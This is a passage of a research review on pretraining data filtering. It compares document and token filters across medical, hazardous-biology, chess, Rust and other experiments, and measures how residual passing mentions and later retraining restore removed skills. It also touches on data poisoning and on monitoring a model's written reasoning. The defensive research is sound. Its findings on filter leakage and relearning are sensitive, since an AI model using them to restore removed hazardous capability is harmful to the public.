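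The thresholds also complicate the comparison, because Rathi and Radford set each one to suit its own classifier. The two filters therefore removed different amounts of text and harmed biology to different degrees. A token filter that removed more text would look better on medical loss for that reason alone. They checked this with models of 521 million weights, varying both thresholds so that the filters removed anywhere from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same medical loss, token filtering consistently did less damage to biology, but this experiment doesn't provide slowdown figures to compare with 30 and 7,000.

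I think the choice of measure matters more than either of these, because a model can lower its loss on medical text without learning any medicine.

Rathi and Radford removed non-medical words from their medical test papers, so the test scored the models mostly on the kind of word that the token filter hides. A model never trained to produce the word "catheter" might give it a probability of one in a million, for a loss of 13.8. Training on a few novels that contain the word might raise the probability to one in ten thousand, for a loss of 9.2, without teaching the model what a catheter is for.

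Shilov and colleagues fitted an adjustment to the model's output after training so that very low probabilities for a filtered subject's vocabulary wouldn't inflate the loss. Rathi and Radford used the raw loss. They acknowledge that it favours loss masking, so they also tested the models on questions. The gap was also narrower when Rathi and Radford retrained the largest models on medical text. The model with token removal needed about nine times as many tokens to catch up as the one with document filtering.

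Another of their experiments suggests that medical words are unfamiliar to a model trained with token filtering. They trained the largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with token removal learned this best and refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford argue that token filtering turns the task into distinguishing trained words from untrained ones. Document filtering doesn't allow this shortcut, presumably because the remaining training text still mentions plenty of medical words in passing.

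Passing mentions clearly leave a model familiar with medical vocabulary, and the printed answers suggest that they also teach some loose associations. It is uncertain how much of the slowdown reflects anything beyond that.

### Medical passages in documents that the filter keeps

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ran a comparison in which missed documents matter much less. They mainly study a method that makes a model worse at medicine during training by adding, after every 50 ordinary steps, one step that raises its loss on medical documents. For comparison, they also trained models with only a document filter or only a token filter, again on FineWeb-Edu and with nearly the same definition of medicine.

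The document filter dropped the most medical-looking documents until 20% of the corpus was gone. On labelled test pages, this caught 99% of medical documents, but more than half of what it dropped wasn't medical. (The threshold with the highest F1 would have left in 15% of medical documents, which shows how many a filter of the kind Rathi and Radford used can miss.) With so few medical documents left, most of the remaining text about medicine was in documents about other subjects.

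They then measured the loss on the correct answers to test questions, without showing the model any answer options. The table gives the increase in loss over an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Weights | Filter | Share of tokens removed | Medical questions | Biology questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | Document | 20% | +1.39 | +0.49 | +0.03 |
| 113 million | Token | 15% | +2.39 | +0.80 | +0.16 |
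| 521 million | Document | 20% | +1.37 | +0.40 | +0.01 |
| 521 million | Token | 15% | +2.61 | +0.72 | +0.12 |
| 1.03 billion | Document | 20% | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| 1.03 billion | Token | 20% | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |

In the largest model, where both filters removed 20% of tokens, document filtering made each token of a correct medical answer about 3.6 times less probable on average, compared with about 21 times for token removal. The model therefore seems to have learned a good deal from medical passages in the remaining documents, even with 99% of medical documents gone.

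Token removal did 2.4 times as much damage to medicine as document filtering, but it also did 2.3 times as much to biology. It slightly raised the loss on general web text, which document filtering slightly lowered. According to Glarou and Jaggi, the token threshold with the highest F1 would have hidden only 9.2% of tokens, so a filter that hides 20% must remove a lot of text that is only loosely medical. Losing that text probably caused some of the extra damage. The correct answers consist largely of medical terms, so unfamiliar vocabulary also inflates these numbers.

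Glarou and Jaggi suggest that removing medical passages from otherwise harmless documents may become more important as models grow. Their evidence is indirect. When they retrained the models on medical papers, the token-filtered model matched the actively suppressed one on medical questions sooner at 1.03 billion weights than at 521 million.

### Scattering errors through the labels

In one experiment, Rathi and Radford came close to adding scattered medical text back in controlled amounts. They randomly flipped some of their best token classifier's labels, so that some medical tokens counted as ordinary and some ordinary ones as medical. Flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. They trained models of up to 521 million weights at each error level.

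Small increases in the error rate weakened the filter a great deal, and further increases had less and less effect. Flipping 5% of labels restores one in twenty of the medical tokens the classifier had caught, spread evenly over the corpus. That was evidently enough for the models to regain much of the ability they had lost to the filter. The flips also hid some ordinary text, but that can't explain the result, because it would make a model worse at predicting medical papers.

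The curve starts as steeply as the one for leaked Spanish stories, so the steep start appears both when the residual is concentrated in whole documents and when it is scattered one token at a time. The two experiments used different subjects and measures, so we can't tell from them which kind of residual a model learns more from per token.

A token that survives by chance also tells a model less than a natural mention does. The line about smoking the hives to calm the bees connects smoke, hives and calm, whereas a lone "catheter" in a passage that is otherwise hidden or masked is connected to much less. Stray tokens can still teach a model that certain words exist and roughly how common they are, which lowers raw loss a lot. The experiment is good evidence that a small, scattered remainder of medical text restores a model's ability to predict medical words, but weaker evidence about whether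 the model could answer a medical question.

A filter can also be partial because it starts late. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40% of training unfiltered before masking medical tokens, the filter became about ten times less effective. The unfiltered portion contained a large amount of medical text, including complete documents, but all of it came early in training.

A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold, which removes more medical text and more of everything else. Rathi and Radford found that this works if the model is large enough to learn the other subjects from what remains, though every increase in the amount removed did some harm. When they held the amount removed at 20% of tokens and varied only the classifier, more accurate classifiers still made stronger filters.

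### Would much larger models reverse the trend?

In Rathi and Radford's series, both filters became more effective with scale. As compute increased, medical loss fell more slowly in the filtered models than in the unfiltered ones, so the slowdown kept growing up to the largest model. Marosi and Antal later proposed an explanation based on how much the rest of a corpus contributes to a skill.

Rathi and Radford nonetheless worry that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through a filter, or from a handful of examples it finds with a search tool while answering. Shilov and colleagues raise a similar concern, citing research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful documents in the training text. The number of documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models grew, even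 though larger models train on far more text. If missed documents work the same way, a filter that lets through a fixed percentage will let through too many once the corpus is large enough.

The translation experiments with PaLM also point towards a reversal, since filtering out foreign text hurt the larger model much less than the smaller one. But the subjects differ, because a model can partly guess French from English and has no similar way to guess the cause of botulism. The measures also differ, as Rathi and Radford's trend is in loss. They have no trend for usable knowledge because they asked medical questions only of their largest models, as the smaller ones couldn't answer them even without a filter.

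Glarou and Jaggi's figures partly fill that gap. Document filtering harmed medical answers about equally in models from 113 million to 1.03 billion weights. It also raised the loss on medical papers by similar amounts, 0.23 for the model with 521 million weights and 0.21 for the largest. A steady difference in loss can still appear as a growing slowdown, because each further improvement takes more compute as models grow. This may explain some of the apparent strengthening of document filters. Token filtering did more damage in larger models, but the filter for the largest one also removed more text.

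None of these medical models had more than 1.8 billion weights, and Rathi and Radford call for tests beyond 7 billion. They expect filtering to remain useful even if the trend reverses, because a model that has to work out medicine from a few passing mentions would need to reason about it at length in writing. Monitoring software would then have much more text in which to detect that reasoning.

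## Biology documents removed while passing mentions stay

The medical models were too small to answer hard questions even when trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues trained larger models, with 6.9 billion weights, and tested them on specialist biology. Their filter dropped documents that used several of the subject's technical terms and kept the rest, including any that mentioned the subject once in passing. On the strictest version of the test, the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing.

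### Two terms from a blocklist

The researchers filtered out biology that is related to bioweapons but harmless in itself, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They had a language model go through 15,231 research papers on this subject and list technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. They told it to skip everyday words and words that Covid had made common, such as "pandemic". They then discarded terms that were irrelevant or too frequent in other biology papers, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

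The filter flagged any document with two or more of these terms, though one sentence in the paper gives the rule as "more than two". The other 91.58% of pretraining documents, about 375 million, stayed in. In the full version of the filter, a classifier decides whether to drop each flagged document. The two main versions skip this step for the pretraining text and drop everything flagged.

Even a thriller about an epidemic stays if it uses only everyday words. But the filter also removed many passing mentions. Random samples of the removed text include a news report on oil prices during Covid and the Wikipedia page for a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. In another version, the classifier reviewed the flagged pretraining documents and removed only those it scored above 0.5, which came to 0.94% of the corpus instead of 8.42%. By that measure, about eight in nine of the documents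 that the blocklist removed weren't really about the subject.

The rule also limits what a model can learn from the remaining mentions. Suppose a blocklist for beekeeping contains "varroa", a mite that kills bees, and "oxalic acid", a treatment for it. A gardening column that mentions varroa in a neighbour's hive stays in the corpus. A column that mentions oxalic acid as a way to kill varroa contains two listed terms, so the filter removes it. No remaining document can connect one listed term to another, and many specialist questions are about such connections.

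### Scores with and without the filter

Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens, half from web text and half from a mix of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and worked instructions. The filtered models trained on a little of their text more than once to reach the same total. Everything else was identical, so any large difference in scores should come from the filter.

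O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option questions written by subject experts. To find questions that models can answer by shortcuts, they gave three other models only the answer options. All three picked the right answer for 405 questions, which the researchers set aside.

They also built a stricter version that doesn't show the model the answer options. Software computes the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. This format worked for 1,076 questions.

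In the table, the strong filter drops every flagged document in both stages of training. The weak filter does the same in the first stage, but in the second it drops only the flagged documents that the classifier rejects.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 with shortcuts | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
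| No options shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing at random would score 25% on the first five rows. The filters hardly affected general ability, and the model trained with the weak filter scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one. On the 868 multiple-choice biology questions, the filtered models scored 9 or 10 points above chance, about half the unfiltered model's margin. O'Brien and colleagues describe the filtered models' biology scores as near random chance, which is accurate when the models see no answer options but not for these questions.

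Much of that remaining margin could be guesswork. The three models that saw only the options, not the questions, scored 50 to 55% on the full test. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three got right. On the other 868, the three models scored 27 to 34%, which is close to the filtered models' scores. Guessing can probably achieve more than that, because the removed questions were the ones these three models guessed best.

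### An upper limit on what the mentions taught

O'Brien and colleagues didn't train a model on text without passing mentions, so their experiment can only set an upper limit on how much was learned from mentions, missed documents and inference combined.

With 1,076 questions, chance can move a score by about 2.6 points in either direction. The strongly filtered model's true score without options is therefore unlikely to be more than 2 points above guessing, compared with 11 points for the unfiltered model. As far as this test can measure, the filtered model probably learned less than a fifth as much from all three sources together as the unfiltered model learned.

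This is more striking given how many dedicated documents the filter may have missed. If the 0.94% of documents that the classifier scored above 0.5 were the relevant ones, and the blocklist missed 2% of them, its miss rate on labelled test sets, then roughly 80,000 dedicated documents stayed in. This estimate is rough because nobody measured the miss rate on the pretraining text itself. The contrast with the leaked Spanish stories is still large, although that test required only predictable Spanish, not specialist facts.

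One variant of the filter comes closer to testing the effect of passing mentions. It used the classifier in both stages of training, which restored flagged documents that the classifier labeled as being about something else. These documents are the most likely to contain several passing mentions, including ones that connect two listed terms. The resulting model scored 35.3% on the 868 questions and 25.7% without answer options. The strongly filtered model scored 35.4% and 24.4% in the same set of results, so the difference is within the margin of error.

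This evidence is weaker because the classifier was so strict. Its threshold of 0.0105 was low enough to reject a programmer's question about hiding source code, so the documents it kept may have contained very little biology.

A model might also learn facts from mentions without being able to produce them on a test, but experiments with further training make this less likely. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on unrelated Wikipedia text, the models' biology scores didn't rise. The same training quickly restored the knowledge of models that had learned the subject and then been trained to suppress it. Even after training on 305 million tokens of papers on the filtered subject, the filtered models hadn't caught up with the unfiltered one.

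The filtered models could still read about the subject. On a separate set of 1,000 questions, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract of the relevant paper. The researchers had asked for questions that a layperson could easily answer from the abstract, so answering them required little more than matching words. This is consistent with the results from medicine, where document filtering left loose associations but few specific facts.

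### Why did the mentions teach so little?

The most obvious explanation is that answering the questions requires specialist detail that passing mentions don't contain. WMDP-Bio's questions come from research papers, and most of the documents the filter removed in the second stage of training were scientific papers. A question may therefore depend on a result that rarely appears outside the specialist literature. The wrong options are also often technical and plausible, so loose associations don't help much.

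*Bergson* (2026), a paper on a software library for tracing a model's abilities back to its training text, provides some support for this. It further trained the strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from papers on the removed subject, and estimated how much each token had helped on the test. Retraining without the most helpful 10% of tokens raised the loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. So even in dedicated documents, a small share of the text provided much of the benefit. A passing mention would have to contain one of those useful passages to help as much, which seems unlikely for most mentions. But this measurement covers tokens in specialist papers, and nobody has repeated it on natural mentions.

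Another possibility is that the questions combine several facts. If a model has a 60% chance of knowing each of three facts, and knowing one doesn't affect the others, it has only a 22% chance of knowing all three. On a test of such questions, partial knowledge would look like ignorance. O'Brien and colleagues describe WMDP-Bio as a test of factual knowledge, which suggests that many questions need only one fact. They didn't record how many facts each question requires, so we can't tell from their data.

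The model may also have seen too few mentions of each fact. Suppose one in a hundred of the 375 million remaining documents contains a listed term. That would be 3.75 million mentions, or about 600 per term. Most would be of the common terms, and few would state the fact needed to answer a particular question. This explanation is plausible because, in experiments with biographical facts covered in a later section, models may learn nothing about a fact that appears below a certain frequency. But the paper reports only how many documents were flagged, not how often any fact appears in the remaining ones. A researcher could test this explanation by searching the remaining text for the answer to each question, then comparing the filtered model's scores on questions with many, few and no matches. The same search would also test the first explanation by showing which answers never appear in passing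 mentions.

The models were also small by current standards, and even the unfiltered one had learned little biology, scoring 43% on the 868 questions. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights and far more training text, scored 65%. Even a version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights scored 52%, so the amount and quality of training probably matter more here than size. If a model learns so little from whole documents, its failure to learn from mentions isn't surprising. A better-trained model might learn more from both, but all the models in this experiment had the same size and training length, so the results can't show whether the gap would widen or close.

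Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data for models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The filter did more damage in larger models, up to 3 billion weights. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, so greater size didn't make up for the missing data. However, each entry in a protein database is a single sequence, with nothing like a passing mention, so the experiment tests only inference from related data.

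OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model with about 120 billion weights, and focused especially on hazardous biology, according to documentation quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). The model still scored 86.3% on WMDP-Bio, almost the same as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 86.4%, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). OpenAI may have removed only more dangerous material and left in most of what this test covers, or the model may have learned the answers from what remained. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI hasn't released an unfiltered version of the model.

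Of the four explanations, the paper's data best support the need for specialist detail, though only indirectly. The blocklist rule strengthens that support because it removed the passing mentions most likely to contain such detail. A filter that leaves those mentions in might therefore perform worse than this one.

### Anthropic's filter and a smaller effect

Anthropic ran a similar experiment, with weaker results. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored every document for harmfulness, and they dropped those above a threshold. They then trained one model on the filtered text and one on unfiltered text, with the same number of examples.

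At a threshold of 0.939, the filter lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of harmless abilities. Measured from the 25% that guessing would achieve, this is a reduction of a third:

$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}=0.33$$

On the full set of WMDP-Bio questions, the same calculation gives 46% for the strong filter of O'Brien and colleagues and 42% for their weak one. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's filter covered more kinds of weapon and Chen and colleagues describe the size of their models only as "medium". They also don't report setting aside questions with shortcuts, so some of the remaining 5.8 points above chance may come from guesses that use those shortcuts.

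Part of the difference could come from passing mentions. A classifier that judges a whole document may give a low score to one with a single harmful sentence, while the blocklist drops any document with two listed terms, however long it is. The missed documents could explain the difference just as well, and Chen and colleagues don't separate the two explanations.

Their tests of the classifier didn't cover passing mentions. They had a language model write harmful documents by answering WMDP questions, and harmless ones by answering ordinary science questions. The chosen classifier reached an F1 of 0.94 on these, but because each document answered a single question, the result doesn't show how the classifier would treat a long travel article with one harmful paragraph.

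Performance on these artificial documents also predicted filtering results poorly. A larger model reached an F1 of 0.96, but when the researchers added it as a second check, the trained model's score on harmful questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect real pretraining documents differ too much from the artificial ones. Pages that mix subjects may be part of that difference.

They also tried flagging documents by how densely the text named certain harmful things. A long document with one such name scores low on this measure, so the method would still miss most isolated mentions. Adding the measure to the classifier didn't consistently improve the results.

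### What developers reported in 2026

Public accounts of filtering give too little detail to show how developers handle passing mentions. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies "are incredibly secretive" about pretraining. Meta lists training-data filtering and safety training among the protections for its model Muse Spark.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the company removed sexual and other unsuitable content from the pretraining text for Beam, a model with 501 billion weights. The report leaves filters for individual harms to future work and doesn't discuss passing mentions of dangerous subjects. However, Reflection AI removed sensitive personal details from the whole corpus, including by redacting text, which works much like a token filter.

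## Chess, Rust and astronomy with a measured share left in

Marosi and Antal chose how much text on the filtered subject remained after filtering, an amount nobody knew in the biology experiments. They trained models on anywhere from all of a subject's training signal to none of it, both in chess, where software can label every position exactly, and in web text, where labels are rougher. No other study comes as close to a matched comparison of concentrated and scattered text.

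### Games in which nobody gives check

Some subjects, such as check in chess, come up so often that a document filter would have to remove most of the corpus. Of the online games that Marosi and Antal used, 90.9% contain a check, and a filter would have to drop all of them. Replies to check are much rarer, at about 7% of all moves.

A player in check has to move the king, capture the attacking piece or block the attack. Models whose training games contained no checks chose between these replies almost as well as unfiltered models, but put only about half of their probability on legal moves.

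The filtered models matched the player's choice 65 to 68% of the time. Always picking the legal move that is most common in the training games would match it about 40% of the time, so move frequency alone can't explain their accuracy. A stricter test used pairs of positions in which the same piece can make the same two moves, but only move A gets out of check on one board and only move B does on the other. A model that didn't use the rest of the board would rank the same move higher both times and fail every pair. Although the filtered models had never seen a check in training, they had learned much of what keeps a king safe. The smallest, with 9.7 million weights, ranked the legal move higher on both boards in 65% of pairs, and the largest, with 163 million, did so in 78%. Unfiltered models did so in 93 to 97%.

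But these models hadn't learned that a check takes priority. The clearest evidence comes from a related model that was trained on ordinary games but not on the replies to check. It put 48% of its probability on moves that were illegal only because the king was in check, compared with 2% for the unfiltered model. When Marosi and Antal restored the replies to its training, the first million tokens moved about a third of the probability away from such moves, mostly to king moves. The model learned the rule from the restored examples, but its ranking of the legal replies didn't change because it had already learned from the rest of the games which ones were good.

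A few examples may teach only part of a rule, though. In another test, a model that had seen only games without checks was given 3,072 examples of replies to a knight's check, which can't be blocked because knights jump over other pieces. The probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% in positions with a knight check. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, that probability fell from 39% to 35%, the same drop as after 3,072 ordinary moves. Giving the model 3,072 examples of blocks raised it to 89% in those positions. These are single runs, and only 92 test positions required a block, but they suggest that if passing mentions cover only the popular parts of a subject, a model may not learn the other parts from them.

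### Leaving in a chosen share

Marosi and Antal varied how much a model learned directly about check by masking the loss on all but a fraction f of the replies to check, chosen effectively at random. They call this thinning, and f is the residual share.

In one control, masking an equal number of random moves didn't slow the learning of replies to check. In another, training on every reply at a tenth of the normal strength had the same effect as training on a tenth of the replies at full strength. A model can therefore learn as much from many weak examples as from a few strong ones, at least if the examples are otherwise alike and their total strength is the same.

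Any model gets better at everything as it trains, so Marosi and Antal also compared the models at equal background loss, here the prediction error on all moves except replies to check. They measured competence as the probability a model gave to legal replies, divided by the total it gave to legal replies and moves that leave the king under attack. A model with 9.7 million weights, trained with 10% of the replies left in, had to lower its background loss 0.40 further than the unfiltered model to reach 70% competence. In models of up to 3 billion weights, this delay was between 0.29 and 0.49 at 70% competence and above, and it hardly depended on model size.

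### How much does the last 3% matter?

Corpus support, τ, is how much a model learns about check from the rest of the games, divided by how much the replies add. Suppose the odds of a legal move over one that leaves the king under attack are 0.5 to 1 without any replies in training, and 10.5 to 1 with all of them. The replies then add 10, so τ is 0.5 divided by 10, or 0.05.

Marosi and Antal assume that a model's prediction is a weighted average of what it learns from the replies and what it learns from the rest of the corpus. The odds at a position are then proportional to f + τ, so they are (f + τ)/(1 + τ) times the odds for the unfiltered model, where f is 1.

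Their measure of competence pools thousands of positions. In some, the model is already almost certain, so a change in the odds hardly alters the total. A factor κ, between 0.55 and 0.67 in chess, corrects for this. The change in the logarithm of the pooled odds is

$$\Delta = \kappa\,\ln\frac{f+\tau}{1+\tau}$$

For a model with 64 million weights at a background loss of 1.95, κ is 0.63 and τ is 0.023. The table compares the formula with measurements averaged over background losses from 1.85 to 2.05. The last column converts the formula's result into competence, assuming the unfiltered model would score 90%.

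| Share of replies kept (f) | Change in log odds, formula | Change in log odds, measured | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.73 | −0.73 | 81% |
| 10% | −1.33 | −1.32 | 70% |
| 3% | −1.86 | −1.88 | 58% |
| 1% | −2.16 | −2.12 | 51% |
| 0 | −2.39 | | 45% |

Removing the first 97% of the replies lowers the log odds by 1.86, and removing the last 3% lowers them by only another 0.53, because f and τ add together. Once f has fallen to τ, half of the model's remaining knowledge comes from the rest of the corpus, so removing all the replies that are left can at most halve the odds at any position. A developer who has already brought the residual share below τ gains little by searching for more mentions to remove.

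But τ shrinks as a model improves. In chess, it fell from about 0.15 at a background loss of 2.8 to about 0.014 at 1.85. Over that range, the unfiltered model's odds grew fivefold, while the odds of a model with no training on replies grew 1.5-fold. At equal background loss, τ showed no trend with model size, so it depends on how good the model has become at everything else.

Leaving in 3% of the replies multiplies the odds at a position by 1.2 when τ is 0.15 and by 3.1 when τ is 0.014, compared with leaving in none. Because τ falls as models improve, a small residual adds more to what a better model can infer, and the residual share has to be lower before it stops mattering. The fall in τ also explains why Rathi and Radford found that medical filters became more effective with scale, since a better filtered model falls further behind its unfiltered counterpart.

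A good part of τ comes from closely related material. In check-free positions, players still avoid moves that would expose their own king. When Marosi and Antal masked the moves played in positions where this was a risk, corpus support fell by 63%. Masking random groups of positions lowered it by 33% or 19%, roughly in proportion to the number masked. A filter aimed at beekeeping would similarly leave in text on wasps or on keeping other animals.

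The formula's general shape seems to hold widely, but the chess value of τ doesn't carry over to other subjects. In a web-text model with 7 billion weights, Marosi and Antal kept 30% of the training signal from statements of a country's capital. When they took τ from a model that had none of that signal, the formula missed the measured change by 0.14 on average. When they used only f and ignored τ, it missed by 0.61. In other areas, including the board game Othello and subject-verb agreement in English, the formula was off by 0.26 to 1.7 unless they fitted κ and τ to the thinned models themselves.

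The formula also treats the residual as a random sample of ordinary examples. Passing mentions contain less detail than ordinary examples, so if they make up 3% of the tokens on a subject, the correct value of f is probably below 3%.

### Whole games against scattered moves

Thinning scatters the remaining replies to check as widely as possible. To concentrate them, Marosi and Antal filtered whole games. They dropped most games with a check and replaced them with new games that had passed the same filter. They left the same shares of replies to check as thinning had, 10% and 3%.

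Hitting those shares takes a surprisingly good filter when a subject is so common. If the filter catches a share γ of the games with a check, the remaining share of replies is

$$f = \frac{1-\gamma}{0.058+0.942\,(1-\gamma)}$$

where 0.058 is the share of moves that come from check-free games. A filter that catches 99% of the games leaves an f of 15%, because the games it misses make up a large part of a corpus that has lost nearly everything else. To reach 3%, it has to catch 99.8%. For a rare subject such as beekeeping, replacing the removed documents makes almost no difference.

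With 10% of the replies left, filtering whole games delayed the skill by 87% as much as thinning did. With 3% left, it was 78%. So the models learned somewhat more from replies in whole games than from the same share of scattered ones. A curve that Marosi and Antal fitted to the delays from thinning allows a rough conversion. Leaving 3% in whole games delayed the skill about as much as leaving 9% scattered, and 10% in whole games about as much as 15% scattered. (The curve uses a slightly different measure of competence, so these figures are approximate.)

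The experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests the opposite, since scattered Chinese tokens helped more than those in Chinese documents. But neither result compares natural dedicated documents with natural mentions, and the chess result has several other problems.

The most important difference from real passing mentions is the loss masking. In the thinned version, the model could still read every reply but did not train on the masked ones, whereas a model trains on a real mention just as it does on the text around it.

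A game with a check is also more like a travel diary that mentions bees a few times than a dedicated document such as a beekeeping manual. It lasts 70 moves on average, and only about five are replies to check. The experiment really compares a few games in which every reply to check counts with many games in which almost none does.

Filtering also changes the rest of the corpus. Check-free games last only 43 moves on average, so the filtered models were trained on fewer long games and probably fewer endgames. Marosi and Antal partly allowed for this by measuring background loss only on the moves before a game's first check.

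In Marosi and Antal's experiment on molecules, the choice of test data for background loss reversed the result. Chemists write molecules as strings of characters in which a repeated digit marks a ring. In benzene, written c1ccccc1, the first 1 opens the ring and the second closes it. Marosi and Antal either removed whole molecules that contain rings or masked the closing digits, leaving the same share of closing digits in training either way. When they measured background loss on a test set shared by both versions, the model with whole molecules removed learned to close rings 0.19 earlier than the masked model. When they measured it on each model's own kind of training data, the model with whole molecules removed learned this 0.05 later.

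This is probably because a model trained on few ringed molecules is bad at predicting the other characters in them. Its background loss on the shared test therefore stays high, which makes it seem to have learned to close rings at an earlier stage than it did. The same bias could explain some of the chess result. In both areas, the amount of material left in mattered far more than its arrangement.

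### Astronomy, Rust and Chinese documents

Marosi and Antal labelled a web document as astronomy if it was dense in astronomical terms, as Rust if it contained syntax that only Rust uses, and as Chinese if enough of its characters were Chinese. They then ran a classifier on the first 512 tokens of each document and dropped the documents that scored above a threshold. For the strictest filter, they also dropped every document they had labelled as being about the subject.

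At that setting, f is 0 by their count, but the corpus still contains passing mentions. For example, it keeps a novel in which someone looks at Jupiter and an English page with one line of Chinese.

They tested each model on unseen documents about the subject and counted how often its most probable guess was right at the tokens that require knowledge of the subject.

| Subject | Weights | All labelled documents removed | Unfiltered |
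|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 20 million | 21.7% | 32.4% |
| Astronomy | 300 million | 33.4% | 45.9% |
| Rust | 20 million | 38.8% | 58.9% |
| Rust | 300 million | 45.3% | 69.9% |
| Chinese | 20 million | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| Chinese | 300 million | 34.1% | 42.7% |

The filtered models kept between 65% and 81% of the unfiltered models' accuracy. Passing mentions shouldn't be credited with all of this, because a model can also copy a star's name from earlier in the same test document, or guess much of Rust from having read C++. In check-free chess, corpus support can only come from inference. In web text, it combines inference with whatever the model learns from the mentions. Marosi and Antal didn't train a model without the mentions, so their results don't separate the two.

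Chinese had the smallest gap, but the unfiltered models hadn't learned much Chinese either. None of these models was trained on more than 3 billion tokens, so a 0.15% share is at most 4.5 million tokens of Chinese. Wang and colleagues also kept Chinese scarce, but used 600 million tokens of it.

For all three subjects, the gap was a little wider at 300 million weights than at 20 million. If larger models had been much better at learning from passing mentions, the gap should have narrowed. In models with 1 billion weights and 3% of each subject left in, the filters delayed Rust most, by 0.97 in background loss, followed by astronomy at 0.62 and Chinese at 0.29. Filtering one subject had almost no effect on the other two.

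A real filter leaves in the documents that its classifier was least able to recognise, and these may teach less about the subject than a random sample would. For astronomy, Marosi and Antal also trained a model with 300 million weights with a random tenth of the subject left in. They plot its progress beside that of the filtered and thinned models but don't quantify the difference. A single run couldn't settle whether hard-to-recognise documents teach less.

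### Rust in a larger model

Marosi and Antal also filtered Rust from the training text of a model with 7 billion weights, leaving in about 3%. The filtered model was trained on 259,000 tokens of labelled Rust documents, against about 8.7 million for the unfiltered model. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, against 76% for the unfiltered model. Both models were also asked to write 212 short functions, ten times each. 18% of the filtered model's attempts compiled, meaning that they were valid Rust, and 3.8% worked as specified. For the unfiltered model, the figures were 45% and 7.3%.

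They then continued training the filtered model on unfiltered text. It closed half of the gap in term accuracy within 9.4 million tokens, which is 2.1% of the 450 million tokens the unfiltered model had needed from the start of its training to reach the same accuracy.

That figure doesn't count the Rust left in the filtered data. Only about 21,000 of the 9.4 million tokens were Rust, and the model had already read twelve times that amount while the filter was in place. With those earlier tokens included, it had read 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model had when it reached the same accuracy.

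| Gap in term accuracy closed | Text read after the filter ended, relative to the unfiltered model | Rust read in total, relative to the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.1% | 28% |
| Three quarters | 3.4% | 13% |
| Nine tenths | 13% | 18% |

Whether 2.1% or 28% is the fairer figure depends on how much the residual helped. Results from smaller models suggest that the model could have recovered quickly without it. Twelve models with 20 to 300 million weights had trained without any labelled documents on astronomy, Rust or Chinese, and eleven of them closed half the gap with 1.9 to 7.5% of the subject's tokens. The range for Rust was 4.7 to 6.6%. Most of the saving therefore seems to come from general progress, such as familiarity with other programming languages.

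A small residual can still speed up later learning. In chess, models trained with 3% of the replies to check left in needed only a quarter as much further training to learn the skill as models with the same background loss trained on none. A developer who tests a model and finds it incompetent at a subject could therefore miss some of the residual's effect.

The filtered model recovered the ability to write Rust more slowly than the ability to predict it. After 16 million tokens of unfiltered text, more than half the gap in term accuracy had closed, but the share of attempts that compiled had risen only from 18% to 20%. After 126 million tokens, more than three quarters of the gap had closed, and the share that compiled was still 20%. It reached 37% after 500 million tokens, when the unfiltered model was at 41%. As in medicine, the model acquired the subject's vocabulary much more easily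 than the ability to use it. If the same is true of passing mentions, a test of term accuracy will overstate their usefulness.

### How quickly a filtered subject comes back

The speed of relearning matters most for models whose weights are public, since anyone can train such a model on whatever its developer removed. In chess, Marosi and Antal started from the best checkpoints (saved copies) of models that had never trained on replies to check. These needed at most 0.10 to 0.78% of the tokens that a new model needs to learn the skill. Counting the preparatory steps that restart training, which contain none of the replies, raises the share to between 3.1 and 7.5%.

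Some of that speed could come from a well-trained network's ability to learn anything quickly. A control test used a false rule, made by swapping the labels of the replies in a fixed way. A new model learned the false rule about as fast as the real rule. The partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the false rule as for the real one, so most of their advantage was specific to chess as people play it.

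Relearning also took fewer tokens as models progressed through training. Less than halfway through, the 7-billion-weight models that had no training on capitals needed 15% and 22% of the usual tokens to learn them. By the end, they needed 1.8% and 1.1%. In chess and web text, the tokens needed fell about tenfold for each unit by which an unfiltered model at the same stage exceeded the target in log odds.

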